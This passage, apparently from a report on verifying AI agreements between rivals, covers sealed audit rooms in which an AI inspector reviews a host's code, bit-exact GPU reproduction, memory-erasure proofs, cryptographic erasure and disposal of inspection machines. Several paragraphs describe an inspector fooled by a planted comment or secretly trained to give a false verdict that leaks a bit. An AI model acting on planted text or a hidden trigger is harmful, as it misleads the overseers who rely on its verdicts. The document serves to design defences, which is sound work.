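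*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact agreement is possible. Cankaya ran several language models on rented Nvidia GPUs. Two cards of the same type gave results that were identical to the last bit when the software and settings were also the same. The only random differences came from a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

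He then wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. It has to reproduce many quirks of the hardware, and one of its lookup tables takes up 4 gigabytes. He used it to predict the exact results of calculations on four types of Nvidia GPU. Most of these calculations were separate parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but one was a complete pass through it. A computer in the audit room could therefore reproduce an Nvidia GPU's results without any Nvidia hardware.

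To repeat one of the host's calculations, the computers need the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the host divided the model among its chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the GPU processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a model is in use, and recording it takes one number per step. An AI inspector's run is easier to match because the parties can fix all the settings in advance. If the inspector makes random choices when it writes, the computers also need the same random numbers. For another part of the system, Cankaya and colleagues describe a way to generate numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a device combines them.

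Readers of the online draft objected that a single unpredictable component or software update could break exact agreement for a whole data center. Cankaya replied that identical results are normal when people run finished models under fixed conditions. One of them accepted this but argued that training is much harder. Cankaya agrees that training is a separate problem and suggests starting with finished models. His imitation program is a proof of concept that he has not optimized for speed, so a large AI inspector might run very slowly on it. Speed matters less in an audit room, however, because no customers are waiting for results.

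### The flaws that all three share

Comparing outputs doesn't catch an error that all three computers make. Cankaya therefore wants parts from independent sources and as little shared software as possible, though the AI inspector makes this difficult.

If each party brought its own inspector, the three would often disagree about borderline cases. In Rowstron's tests, even a single auditor changed its answers on such cases. To keep disagreements below 1 percent of audits, each of three independent inspectors could give a wrong answer only about once in 300 audits, and no inspector in the published tests was nearly that accurate.

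The parties would therefore probably run the same inspector on all three computers. A planted comment that caused one copy to give a false verdict would then do the same to the others, and the comparison would not catch it. The comparison would also miss a behavior hidden in the inspector's weights. If the inspecting party had secretly trained the model to answer "not compliant" whenever it saw a certain technique, all three computers would give that answer, and the host's own equipment would send out the leaked bit.

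The three-computer design protects much better against rigged chips than against an inspector that is easily fooled or dishonest. One compromise would be for every computer to run the same set of different inspectors and combine their answers by a fixed rule. The computers would still give identical outputs, but an attacker would have to fool several models at once.

### Installation, power and disputes

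Cankaya lists several practical problems he has not solved. The inspecting party has to bring its own computer into a rival's data center, where the host will worry about hidden transmitters and the inspecting party about tampering. The computers' power cable is one of the best side channels in the building. Running on batteries during an audit would remove the cable, but the batteries would be more equipment to inspect. Some device also has to generate the light signal that carries data and instructions into the room before the splitters copy it. If one side controlled that device, that side could feed all three computers the same false input. But each computer would use the hashes to detect altered records, and could refuse any program that lacked either side's signature.

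The number of rooms is also undecided. With a room in every data center, secrets would never have to leave the building, even in encrypted form, but each additional room is another place where something can leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, though the host would have to send its data there.

The proposal is least developed on what happens after the computers disagree. A mismatch could mean that somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, with more disclosure at each stage, but treats the details as partly political and outside the scope of his paper. Commenters on his draft warned that if AI inspectors often raise false alarms, the host can break the rules occasionally and wait for the inspecting party to get used to ignoring the alarms. A neutral third party might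 investigate, but would probably have to look at the computers' memory to find out why they disagreed, and that memory contains the secrets the room is supposed to protect.

Cankaya proposes memory wiping mainly as a check on the host's production machines, where filling the memory with known data would destroy the results of undeclared work. He does not describe an equivalent procedure for the audit room. After an audit, all three computers may still contain the host's code, including the two that the host does not own. Until someone erases or destroys those two machines, the host cannot safely let them leave the building.

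## Filling a machine's memory with known data to prove it is empty

A proof of secure erasure tests a computer's memory directly. The host has the whole memory filled with data it knows, then asks for some or all of that data back. If the machine can return the data, it had no room for anything else. The host could instead ask the owners of the other two computers in the sealed room to delete its code, but it would then be relying on their software, and an attestation can only identify that software.

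In most papers on AI verification, the inspecting party uses this test to clear the host's servers of undeclared work. After an AI inspection, the host issues the challenges instead, because its secret may remain on a machine it doesn't own. The inspecting party can also test the host's computer in the room, which may still contain the inspecting party's checklist.

### Random data in, random data out

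The method was invented for sensors and other small devices. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, looked for a way to install new software on a device that might be infected, without trusting anything already on it. Their basic protocol has four steps:

1. A trusted computer sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device writes them over everything else.
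2. The device sends all the bits back.
3. The trusted computer sends the new software.
4. The device confirms that the software has arrived intact.

The first two steps are enough for erasure. Perito and Tsudik also mention this use, for devices that collect sensitive data and should erase it after uploading.

The data has to be random because a machine can store anything regular in less space. If the host filled the memory with zeros, the machine could store just the description "all zeros" and keep the codebase. Random bits have no shorter description. If the machine keeps *y* bits of the host's code, the rest of its memory is *y* bits too small to hold the fill. There are then 2^*y* possible fills for every state that the remaining memory can be in, so the machine's chance of returning the whole fill correctly is at most 2^−*y*. Keeping even one 256-bit encryption key would almost certainly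 make it fail, however fast its processor is.

The guarantee holds only if the hardware is unaltered and the routines that receive and return the data have a little read-only memory, since they cannot overwrite themselves. The device must also keep "radio silence", communicating with nobody else during the test. Otherwise it could send the random bits to a nearby computer and fetch them when it had to return them.

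Early protocols enforced this silence by jamming other radio signals. Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some frequencies. The paper proves that no protocol works if a helper can be right next to the party running the test. A secure protocol does exist if the helper must stay some minimum distance away, however small.

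*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes protocols that rely on the distance between the machine and any outside helper. The verifier requests one randomly chosen block of memory at a time and times each answer. A helper may advise the machine between challenges, but is too far away to supply an answer before the deadline. The machine therefore does not have to be completely isolated, as long as its link to any helper is slow.

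### Growing the data from a seed

Sending enough random data to fill the memory can take a long time. In another of their protocols, Bursuc and colleagues send only a short random seed, from which the machine computes the data itself. But the machine could then delete a piece of the data, keep part of the codebase in its place, and recompute the piece when the host asks for it. The data therefore has to take longer to recompute than the deadline allows.

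The solution is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows that never form a loop. The machine calculates a label for each node:

L(v) = H(v ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)).

H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the nodes with arrows leading to v, and ‖ again joins items end to end. The machine cannot calculate v's label until it has the labels of p₁ to pₖ. It therefore has to compute the hashes along a path one after another, and extra processors do not speed this up.

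The machine stores only the labels that are hard to rebuild. It computes the others as intermediate steps and overwrites them as it goes. A machine could try to cheat by storing a few well-chosen labels from the middle of the graph and working forward from them. To counter this, Bursuc and colleagues use a "depth-robust" graph. If the machine should store *m* labels but keeps only *s*, taken from anywhere in the graph, at least *m* − *s* of the required labels each lie at the end of a path of at least γ nodes whose labels are all missing. Rebuilding any one of these required labels takes at least γ hashes in a row.

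The calculation must also fit in the memory it is filling. Bursuc and colleagues designed their graph so that the machine needs only a small, fixed amount of extra space. They note that the proof for one earlier protocol covered only 1/32 of the memory.

In their own small test, a 3.4-kilobyte program simulated the erasure of 32 kilobytes on a desktop computer in a quarter of a second. They did not test the timed challenges, but estimated from other people's Bluetooth experiments that 128 challenges would take about 10 seconds.

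### The odds of catching a machine that keeps something

Suppose the machine uses a fraction *f* of its memory for something other than the required data. A random challenge asks for a missing piece with probability *f*, so the machine passes it with probability 1 − *f*. It passes *n* independent challenges with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, and the host's chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

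The same formula applies to random audits of a data center. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of 6 kilobytes of malware on a device with 100 kilobytes of memory. After 112 challenges, the malware has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected.

An AI inspector has far more memory, and the secret may be a tiny fraction of it. The table below assumes 130 gibibytes (GiB, about 140 gigabytes) of memory and one challenge per millisecond.

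| What the machine keeps | Share of memory | Challenges for a 95% chance of catching it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole key-value cache of the imagined codebase (33 GB) | 23% | 12 | About 0.01 seconds |
| One layer of that cache (0.4 GB) | 0.3% | About 1,000 | 1 second |
| The codebase as text (400 KB) | 0.0003% | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| One 256-bit key | 0.00000002% | About 13 billion | 5 months |

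A few seconds of challenges would catch a machine that had failed to wipe its cache. If the machine had deliberately saved the text of the codebase, the 112 challenges from the malware example would expose it only about once in 3,000 attempts. The host could save time by sending challenges in batches, but Bursuc and colleagues prove their result for challenges sent one at a time.

The formula also assumes that the attacker never guesses. Bursuc and colleagues prove it for machines that may compress or combine labels in any way, but that never try a hash input or give an answer that might be wrong. For attackers without this restriction, their proof counts each label of *w* bits as only

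*w* − log₂(*m*) − log₂(*q*)

bits long, where *q* is the number of hashes that the machine can calculate before the deadline. With 256-bit labels, 130 GiB of memory and 40,900 hashes, that leaves about 209 bits. The proof then guarantees nothing against a machine that keeps less than about 18 percent of its memory, or 24 GiB. This is a gap in the proof and not a known attack, but a cautious host would want somebody to close it.

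### Tests on a Raspberry Pi and H200 hardware

In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design tried the method on real computers, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The first obstacle was that an ordinary program does not control physical memory. It works in a simulated address space, and the operating system may move its data to disk or shut the program down for using too much memory. Amodo therefore built the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux. If the program overwrote the wrong part of memory, the whole machine crashed.

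On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, the program filled more than 1,900 of the roughly 2,000 megabytes of RAM and all of an attached solid-state disk. The program has to fill all the storage at the same time, because if it filled one device after another, the machine could move the secret to a device that was not being filled.

The next experiments used a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. The processor calculated 40.9 million hashes per second. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which a cheating machine could calculate

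40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

Rebuilding a label has to take more than that. The number must be a power of two in this type of graph, so Amodo chose 65,536. The figure for the GPU was 32,768.

Amodo first considered a single graph for all 130 GiB. The memory holds about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels, but the scaffolding brings the total to 9.1 trillion hashes, about 2,084 per stored label. At 40.9 million hashes per second, that takes about 61 hours. A graph of this size also makes each label far harder to rebuild than a one-millisecond deadline requires.

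Amodo then divided the memory into many small graphs, each with 65,536 stored labels, or 2 mebibytes. According to a formula from Bursuc and colleagues, a graph with 2^*k* stored labels needs about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes per label. Here *k* is 16, which gives 550 hashes per label, about a quarter of the original figure. The processor and GPU can also work on many small graphs in parallel. Scaling up from tests on the H200 server, Amodo estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, excluding the disks, would take 43 minutes.

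The processor and the GPU use different hash functions, each chosen because it runs fast on that device. Each device is therefore less useful for rebuilding labels that belong in the other's memory.

Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte disk had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but after about 12 GiB of writes it slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes per second. Filling a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than a day. There are faster ways to erase disks, but they rely on destroying keys or hardware.

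| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory filled on the Raspberry Pi | Over 1,900 MB of RAM, plus the disk | Measured |
| Hashing speed of the server's processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Time to fill a 1 TB disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Deadline for each answer | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| Time to fill 130 GiB with one graph | About 61 hours | Calculated from the hashing speed |
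| Time to fill a GB200 tray without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
| Time to fill a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from one disk |
| Memory that the wipe does not cover | Under 1 GiB | Target |

These figures correct Amodo's original post, which overlooked part of the rule that only labels that are hard to rebuild may count toward the fill. Using easier labels would have made the wipe look faster than a secure wipe can be.

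The security margin is also fairly small. A machine that hashes 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor could calculate more than 65,536 hashes within the deadline, and the host can't be sure how fast a rival's hardware is. But setting *k* = 20 would make labels 16 times harder to rebuild and, by the formula above, raise the work per label only from 550 to 846 hashes.

Amodo has not yet published its calculation of how many challenges are needed. To check the answers, the host has to calculate the labels too. Small graphs save it a lot of work if it sends only a few hundred challenges, because it can skip any graph it doesn't ask about. But the million challenges needed to find a 400-kilobyte secret would be spread over about 67,000 graphs, roughly 16 per graph, so the host would have to calculate almost all of them. It could do this while the machine is being wiped.

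### Why the air gap matters

A one-millisecond deadline stops a machine from rebuilding labels but not from fetching them. Cankaya gives 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from a server's own memory and one to two microseconds for a fetch from another server over a fast network. A connected machine could therefore fetch hundreds of labels from other servers before the deadline. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a server supplying labels could even be in another city.

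A much shorter deadline might solve this. Cankaya calculates that a well-placed timer could distinguish local from remote memory, because the timing noise on a carefully tuned connection is well under a microsecond, but he knows of no demonstration between servers. Disconnecting the machine is simpler, and the sealed room's air gap already cuts it off from computers outside. The host also has to stop the three computers inside from storing data for one another during the test, which it could do by unplugging the links between them or testing all three at once.

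The proof can work even if the isolation is imperfect. A label has 256 bits, so a helper needs a channel of at least 256 kilobits per second to deliver it within a millisecond. If shielding limits every hidden channel to a few kilobits per second, the label cannot arrive in time.

Perito and Tsudik's original protocol may be the better choice for a machine that really is cut off. Amodo generates the data on the machine because it is planning for whole racks, and sending the 500 terabytes that a rack needs would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. At the same speed, 130 GiB would take about three seconds in each direction. The host could ask for all the data back instead of a sample, which would expose even a single missing key. The host would also not have to worry about the machine's hashing speed or the gap in the proof for seeded data.

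This would require a fast cable from the room to the host and nowhere else. The inspecting party would need to be sure that its machine returned the random data and not its checklist. The host would have to connect the cable after the inspection, because a fast connection during the inspection would undermine containment.

### What a gigabyte can hide

The known data can never fill all of the memory, because the operating system, the drivers and the wiping program need some of it to run. Amodo thinks the unfilled part should be less than 1 GiB, but has not yet achieved that on a large server. A gigabyte may not matter for Amodo's purpose of finding hidden AI workloads, because the weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 times as much.

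For an AI inspector, the same residue is a serious problem:

1,073,741,824 bytes / 400,000 bytes ≈ 2,700.

The memory that the wipe does not cover could hold about 2,700 documents the size of the imagined codebase, or two complete layers of the key-value cache. Even the roughly 100 megabytes left over on the Raspberry Pi could hold about 250 such documents. More challenges would not help, because the host only asks about memory that the wipe is supposed to cover.

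The residue would have to be well under 400 kilobytes to be too small to hold the codebase, and even then it could hold the most valuable parts. The 3.4-kilobyte program that Bursuc and colleagues wrote suggests that the algorithm itself can be small enough. But a server also needs drivers to reach the GPU's memory, and Amodo says it still has to work out how to keep the drivers small.

Cutting the power after the test would help, since most of the residue is in RAM. Switching the machine off without running the test may not be enough, because the host may not trust the RAM. A rigged memory module could secretly keep its contents without power, but overwriting it would still remove the secret. The two methods complement each other, although a rigged module could still preserve whatever was in the residue.

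Neither method covers memory that the host does not know about. Perito and Tsudik state that such software tests are impossible in general if the attacker can modify the hardware. They could reasonably rule out modified hardware for an infected sensor, but in an AI inspection the rival may have built the machine. A disguised memory chip, like those the Russian reviewers of CIVET warned about, could hold the codebase while the declared memory passed every challenge. The host could reduce the risk with random selection, as in the warhead proposals.

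Parts with their own memory pose a similar problem. Amodo does not yet know how to wipe network switches, and Cankaya lists the spare capacity of flash storage, which an ordinary wipe may not reach, as an open question. Bursuc and colleagues caution that proofs of secure erasure, unlike ordinary data-erasure tools, aren't meant to put old data beyond the reach of advanced forensics. Running the inspector on a machine without disks would avoid some of these difficulties.

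### Checking the program that does the wiping

The residue would be less concerning if the host knew exactly what was in it. Two methods use precise timing to show that the part of a machine's memory they check contains only a known program.

In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) developed one for Nvidia's A100 GPU. A program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code, starting from an unpredictable number, while keeping every part of the chip busy. If an attacker adds instructions to it, the program should return the wrong result or take too long. A normal run took 0.4941 seconds on average. Adding one instruction that did nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above the alarm threshold of 0.4964.

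SAGE checks only 524,288 bytes of a GPU's tens of gigabytes of memory. It can show that the GPU is running the approved program, but not that the rest of the memory is empty. The precise result also came from a version without one of the design's defenses, code that rewrites itself as it runs. This defense stops an attacker from running an altered program while computing the checksum from a clean copy. With this defense on, the GPU reached only 75 percent of its top speed, which leaves an attacker some idle time to exploit. Another version restored full speed, but checking the result on the server's processor took 8 to 39 minutes.

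The host would also need something trustworthy to do the timing. SAGE uses an Intel enclave in the same server and does not cover physical attacks on it, so it is a poor fit for a machine that a rival state supplied.

In the other method, an algorithm called MULTIPASS, the host could supply the timer itself. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, tested it on a small ARM computer, with a separate microcontroller as the clock. The algorithm reads the checked memory over and over in an unpredictable order. At each step it updates a running total:

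total ← (total × *x* + (*v* ⊕ *s*)) mod *p*.

Here *v* is the piece of memory just read, *s* is a number derived from the random challenge, ⊕ combines the two bit by bit, *x* is another random number and *p* is a prime. Each step depends on the previous total, so the machine can't skip ahead. The program also fills the processor's registers, the few slots for numbers it is working on. An attacker who hides something in the checked memory has to move the original contents to slower memory, and fetching them on every pass takes time.

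Checking 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory 500 times took about 9.6 seconds, and normal runs varied by only about 185 microseconds. Moving a single piece of data to ordinary RAM added about 4,000 microseconds, and moving it to faster memory, normally used for input and output, added about 1,000. All three statistical rules that Doku and Dinda tried caught every attack, but one also flagged 9 percent of the normal runs in one comparison.

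MULTIPASS can check all of a machine's memory, which SAGE cannot, but it is slow. A single pass over the test computer's 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes. At that speed, 130 GiB would take about 15 hours, though a server would be faster. The evidence was also weaker, because one of the two statistical tests did not clearly separate the attack from normal runs.

Doku and Dinda also describe a shortcut that could be more useful for an inspector. The host would use MULTIPASS to check only the small on-chip memory, and the program there, now known to be genuine, would overwrite everything else. The residue would shrink from a gigabyte of drivers and operating system to a few hundred kilobytes with known contents.

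Nobody has shown that this works on an AI server. It needs a fixed clock speed, and every device that can write to memory on its own must be trustworthy or switched off. Most servers also have built-in firmware that can interrupt any program. Doku and Dinda expect this to be a particular problem on x86 processors, the type in Amodo's server, because the firmware is largely opaque and could contain malicious code.

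## Erasing storage by losing the key or destroying the machine

Disks are the slowest part of a machine to fill with known data, and even a full disk may keep old data in areas that the fill cannot reach. One alternative is cryptographic erasure, in which the machine encrypts everything it stores and later destroys the only key. The other is to destroy the hardware.

### Why deleted files stay on a flash drive

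Solid-state drives store data in flash memory, which they write in small units called pages but can erase only in much larger blocks. A typical block holds 1,024 pages (Ahn and Lee, 2019, *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory*). With pages of 16 kilobytes, a common size, the imagined codebase would fill 25 pages. To erase them right away, the drive might first have to move the other 999 pages elsewhere. Every erasure also wears the block slightly, so manufacturers design drives to erase as seldom as possible.

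When software overwrites a file, the drive writes the new version to an empty page and marks the old page as invalid, but leaves the old contents in place. The drive also makes copies on its own when it frees up space, by copying the valid pages from several blocks into a new one and leaving the old blocks to be erased later. Until then, as Ahn and Lee point out, the same data sits in at least two blocks, and the drive's address table lists only one of them. The computer cannot access the other, but someone who controls the drive's built-in controller can still read it.

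Operating systems can use the TRIM command to tell a drive which data they no longer need. In *Security of IoT Device*, Ahn and Lee (2022) explain that this isn't enough, because a manufacturer that guarantees 1,000 erasures per block will make the drive act on TRIM infrequently. Researchers have also tried to ruin old pages without erasing them, by raising the voltage stored in their cells. One such technique, scrubbing, appeared in 2018, but by 2020 another group had shown that some scrubbed data was recoverable.

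The classic experiment on this problem is *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011). Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognizable pattern, erased them, took them apart and read the memory chips without going through the controller. The built-in erase commands worked when the manufacturer had implemented them correctly, but one drive reported success with its data still intact. Overwriting the whole visible drive twice usually worked, but not always. None of the methods for erasing a single file worked. Today's drives are different, but the experiment still shows that a drive's own report of success is poor evidence of erasure, especially for a host that distrusts the drive's maker.

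### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual American reference on the subject is Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, known as SP 800-88. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this second revision in September 2025 to replace one from 2014. Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes its three levels:

| Level | Typical method | What it protects against |
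|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the storage that the user can reach | Casual attempts at recovery |
| Purge | Cryptographic erasure, or erasing every block | Attacks with laboratory equipment |
| Destroy | Shredding or burning | Any recovery; nobody can use the device again |

Clearing a flash drive does not erase the blocks that are no longer in its address table. A state could recover data from those blocks in a laboratory, so an inspection would need at least a purge.

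An agreement between rivals could not simply cite SP 800-88, because the new revision leaves out most of the technical instructions. For methods other than cryptographic erasure, NIST (2025) instead refers readers to an engineering standard (IEEE 2883), to specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), or to a standard that their own organization has approved. The revision also covers how to establish trust in a manufacturer's implementation of clearing and purging. An ordinary agency might do this by asking the manufacturer for evidence, but in an inspection the other side could control the manufacturer.

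The rules for classified media are stricter. The NSA's manual on sanitizing storage devices requires agencies to grind solid-state drives that have held classified data into very small particles or burn them, and does not accept a purge instead. A state that follows this rule for its own drives is unlikely to accept less for a rival's drive that has held the state's most valuable code.

### How Apple erases by losing the key

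Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is probably the best-documented AI service that relies on cryptographic erasure. It handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the device itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original system, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips:

1. The device prepares a request with the user's prompt and the name of the model it needs. It attaches a single-use credential that does not identify the user.
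2. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, proposes a small group of servers.
4. The device checks each server's attestation against a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The program that ran the model deletes the data belonging to the request.

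The deletion in step 6 is ordinary software deletion. Apple's servers also regularly replace the memory areas that handle user data, to limit the damage in case the deletion misses any. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so only specific, pre-approved records can leave them.

Each server encrypts its data volume (the part of its storage that programs can write to) with random keys. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, creates new keys at every restart and never saves them, so restarting the server cryptographically erases the volume. The old contents, including stale copies, may still be in the flash chips, but nobody has the key to read them. Erasure takes no longer than the restart, however large the disk is. The key stays in use until then, so an inspection machine that worked this way would need to restart after every verdict.

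### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the software image of every production release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when a relevant update is out, if that is sooner. Researchers may therefore see a release only after it has handled requests, but a host would want to examine the software before handing over any code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a kit that runs the server software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac, where researchers can modify and debug it. Apple has also released the source code of some key components, and it offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks.

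Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used the kit to find a flaw in how the servers start up and received $150,000. A server with this flaw would still have passed attestation. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw could have leaked sensitive information, and Apple has fixed it.

Researchers cannot check the hardware in the same way, because the kit contains a virtual Secure Enclave rather than a real one. They can read the real one's firmware, which Apple publishes unencrypted, but they can't test whether the chips in Apple's data centers discard their keys. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls on how it prepares servers for use. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a competing design, raises the more basic objection that Apple's guarantees are questionable because Apple both operates the service and makes the chip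 on which all the trust depends.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which nobody can secretly alter. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Requiring two manufacturers would also improve an inspection, although all of these companies are American.

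One of Apple's defenses would not work in an inspection. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it is running, so it makes sure that nobody can steer a particular user's requests to a particular server. An attacker therefore would not know which server to open. An inspection involves only a few machines, and everyone knows whose secrets they contain.

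### Google's version and the return of memory

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, started with a similar promise. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that the system discards user data when a session ends. At that point, outsiders could check much less of Google's system than of Apple's. Google had commissioned an audit and published hashes of its programs, but it had not published the programs themselves, and inspection of the attestation evidence was only planned.

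In September 2026, Google announced that the service would get a lasting memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, explains that Google will store each user's data encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices. For each request, an enclave decrypts the data, uses it, saves anything new and encrypts it again. Apple seems to be moving in a similar direction. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents, shows that Apple's security guide now describes an agent with "bounded cross-request state", meaning that it keeps limited information between requests.

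In Google's plan, a user who destroys every copy of the key makes the stored data unreadable, whether or not Google deletes it. An AI inspector could work the same way, with the host holding the key to everything the inspector stores. The host would still have to trust the enclave, which has both the key and the decrypted data while it is working.

### When losing the key is not enough

Cryptographic erasure fails if another copy of the key exists. Copies may remain in backups or on key-management servers, and NIST now gives guidance on when keys managed outside the device are acceptable. A copy may also remain on the drive itself. If the drive stores its key in flash memory and "overwrites" it, the old key may survive in an invalid page like any other data. Apple avoids this by never saving the key.

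Losing the key also fails to erase anything the machine wrote without encryption. Apple's guarantee covers the data volume. On an ordinary server, the code could end up in a crash report on an unencrypted partition, or in the memory of a network card. Turning encryption on later does not help with data already on the drive, because old unencrypted copies may remain.

The last danger is that someone breaks the encryption. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to guess a randomly chosen 256-bit key. But if a rigged random number generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, a computer that tries a billion a second will get through all of them in 18 minutes. The keys would still look random to the host. Copies of the encrypted data also outlast the inspection, so a weakness discovered in 20 years would still expose the data.

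The host can protect itself against a rigged generator by contributing its own random number. The machine would then calculate its key as

*K* = H(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂),

where H is a hash function, *r*₁ comes from the host and *r*₂ from the machine. If the host picks 256 random bits for *r*₁ and destroys its copy, a predictable *r*₂ no longer helps anyone guess the key. TRIS, the warhead-measuring device, combined two numbers in much the same way.

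But none of this stops a rigged machine from keeping *K*. Cryptographic erasure reduces what must be erased from terabytes to 32 bytes, but those 32 bytes are very hard to find. Good encryption makes data look random, and a key looks random too. If the machine wrote its key somewhere on the encrypted disk, the host could read the entire disk and not notice. Filling the RAM with known data would not help either, because the key would be on the disk.

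Cryptographic erasure therefore works well for Apple's customers, who trust the hardware, but it proves very little to a party that doesn't. It would be useful mainly as a second layer of protection, in case a drive is lost or stolen on the way to the shredder.

### Memory that outlives the power

RAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman and colleagues cut the power to ordinary computers and read what was left in their memory chips. The data faded over several seconds at normal temperatures. When they cooled the chips with spray from an upside-down can of compressed air, it lasted for many minutes, long enough to move the chips to another computer. They were mainly looking for encryption keys, which they recovered even after some of the bits had faded and used to read encrypted disks.

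Memory has changed since 2008, and many servers now encrypt it. Still, the experiment suggests a precaution that takes almost no effort: after the shutdown, both sides should watch the machine sit unpowered at room temperature for an hour or so before anyone opens it.

For GPUs, the better-known problem is data that remains while the power is on. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, one program could read enough of what another had left in a small working memory on the chip to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs. An attacker can't simply unplug the high-bandwidth memory inside a data-center GPU's package, but could try to restart the GPU quickly with different software. The reset wipe described in Nvidia's patents should prevent this, though a host would want to see it tested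 by restarting the GPU and looking for leftover data.

### Three endings for the machine

Suppose the inspecting party supplies a machine that reads the host's codebase in a sealed room on the host's territory and returns its verdict. The parties can then wipe the machine and return it to the inspecting party, leave it with the host permanently, or destroy it while both watch.

| Ending | What the host gains | What the inspecting party risks | Hardware cost |
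|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped and returned | Little; it has to trust the wipe | Little; its keys, model and criteria come home with the machine | Lowest, since any site can use the machine again |
| Stays with the host | No copy leaves its territory | The host can search the machine for keys, model weights and criteria, with no time limit | One machine per site if it stays in service there, otherwise one per inspection |
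| Destroyed before both | Nobody can ever read the machine, including any hidden memory | It can no longer examine the machine for tampering | One machine per inspection |

Returning the machine is the riskiest choice for the host, because it has to rely on wiping hardware that its rival built. If the wipe fails, the host will probably never find out.

If the machine stays, the inspecting party, rather than the host, has to worry about what data it retains. This problem is easier to solve because the inspecting party built the machine. It can know that the RAM is volatile and that no key is hidden on the disk, so it has good reason to trust a cryptographic erasure that the host should not trust. It would still need seals and a tamper switch to stop the host from altering the machine before the wipe, or from opening it and cooling the chips while the criteria are still in memory.

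The three secrets also differ in how much their loss would matter. The inspecting party can give each machine its own signing key and cancel it after the verdict, so a stolen key could not sign later verdicts. The host probably already has the model's weights. The criteria are the most sensitive, but the inspecting party could limit the damage by bringing only that day's questions and changing them each time.

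An inspecting party that leaves the machine behind also cannot take it apart to look for tampering. It could choose at random between identical machines, as in the warhead proposals, and take one home to examine, but this would not show what the host did to the other machine afterward.

Destroying the machine in front of both parties also deals with hidden memory, provided that they destroy everything. A memory chip that comes through the shredder whole may still hold data, which is why the NSA wants such small particles. The inspecting party also has to be sure that the host has not swapped in a similar machine and kept the original to study. The host has less to fear from a swap, since it controls who and what leaves the building.

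The price of the hardware is unlikely to decide the matter. Suppose that a machine costs $300,000, that the parties hold 20 inspections a year, and that each one uses two machines that the host does not own, as in the three-computer room. Destroying all of them would cost

20 × 2 × $300,000 = $12 million a year.

A pair kept at one site would have a one-time cost of $600,000. Twelve million dollars is a lot for a commercial audit but very little for a state protecting a leading AI developer's training methods.

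The parties could also combine the endings. The machines would stay in the sealed room between inspections, without disks if possible, and be shut down and have their memory tested each time. If the machines need disks or other small parts that keep data without power, the parties could destroy and replace those parts after every inspection. They would destroy the rest of a machine only when it breaks down or the agreement ends. This would keep most of the savings of reuse, and no part exposed to the host's code would leave the building intact. However, a hidden memory chip could carry secrets from one inspection to the next, and a rigged machine would then have many more verdicts in which to leak them.

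## An inspector that was fine-tuned on the secret material

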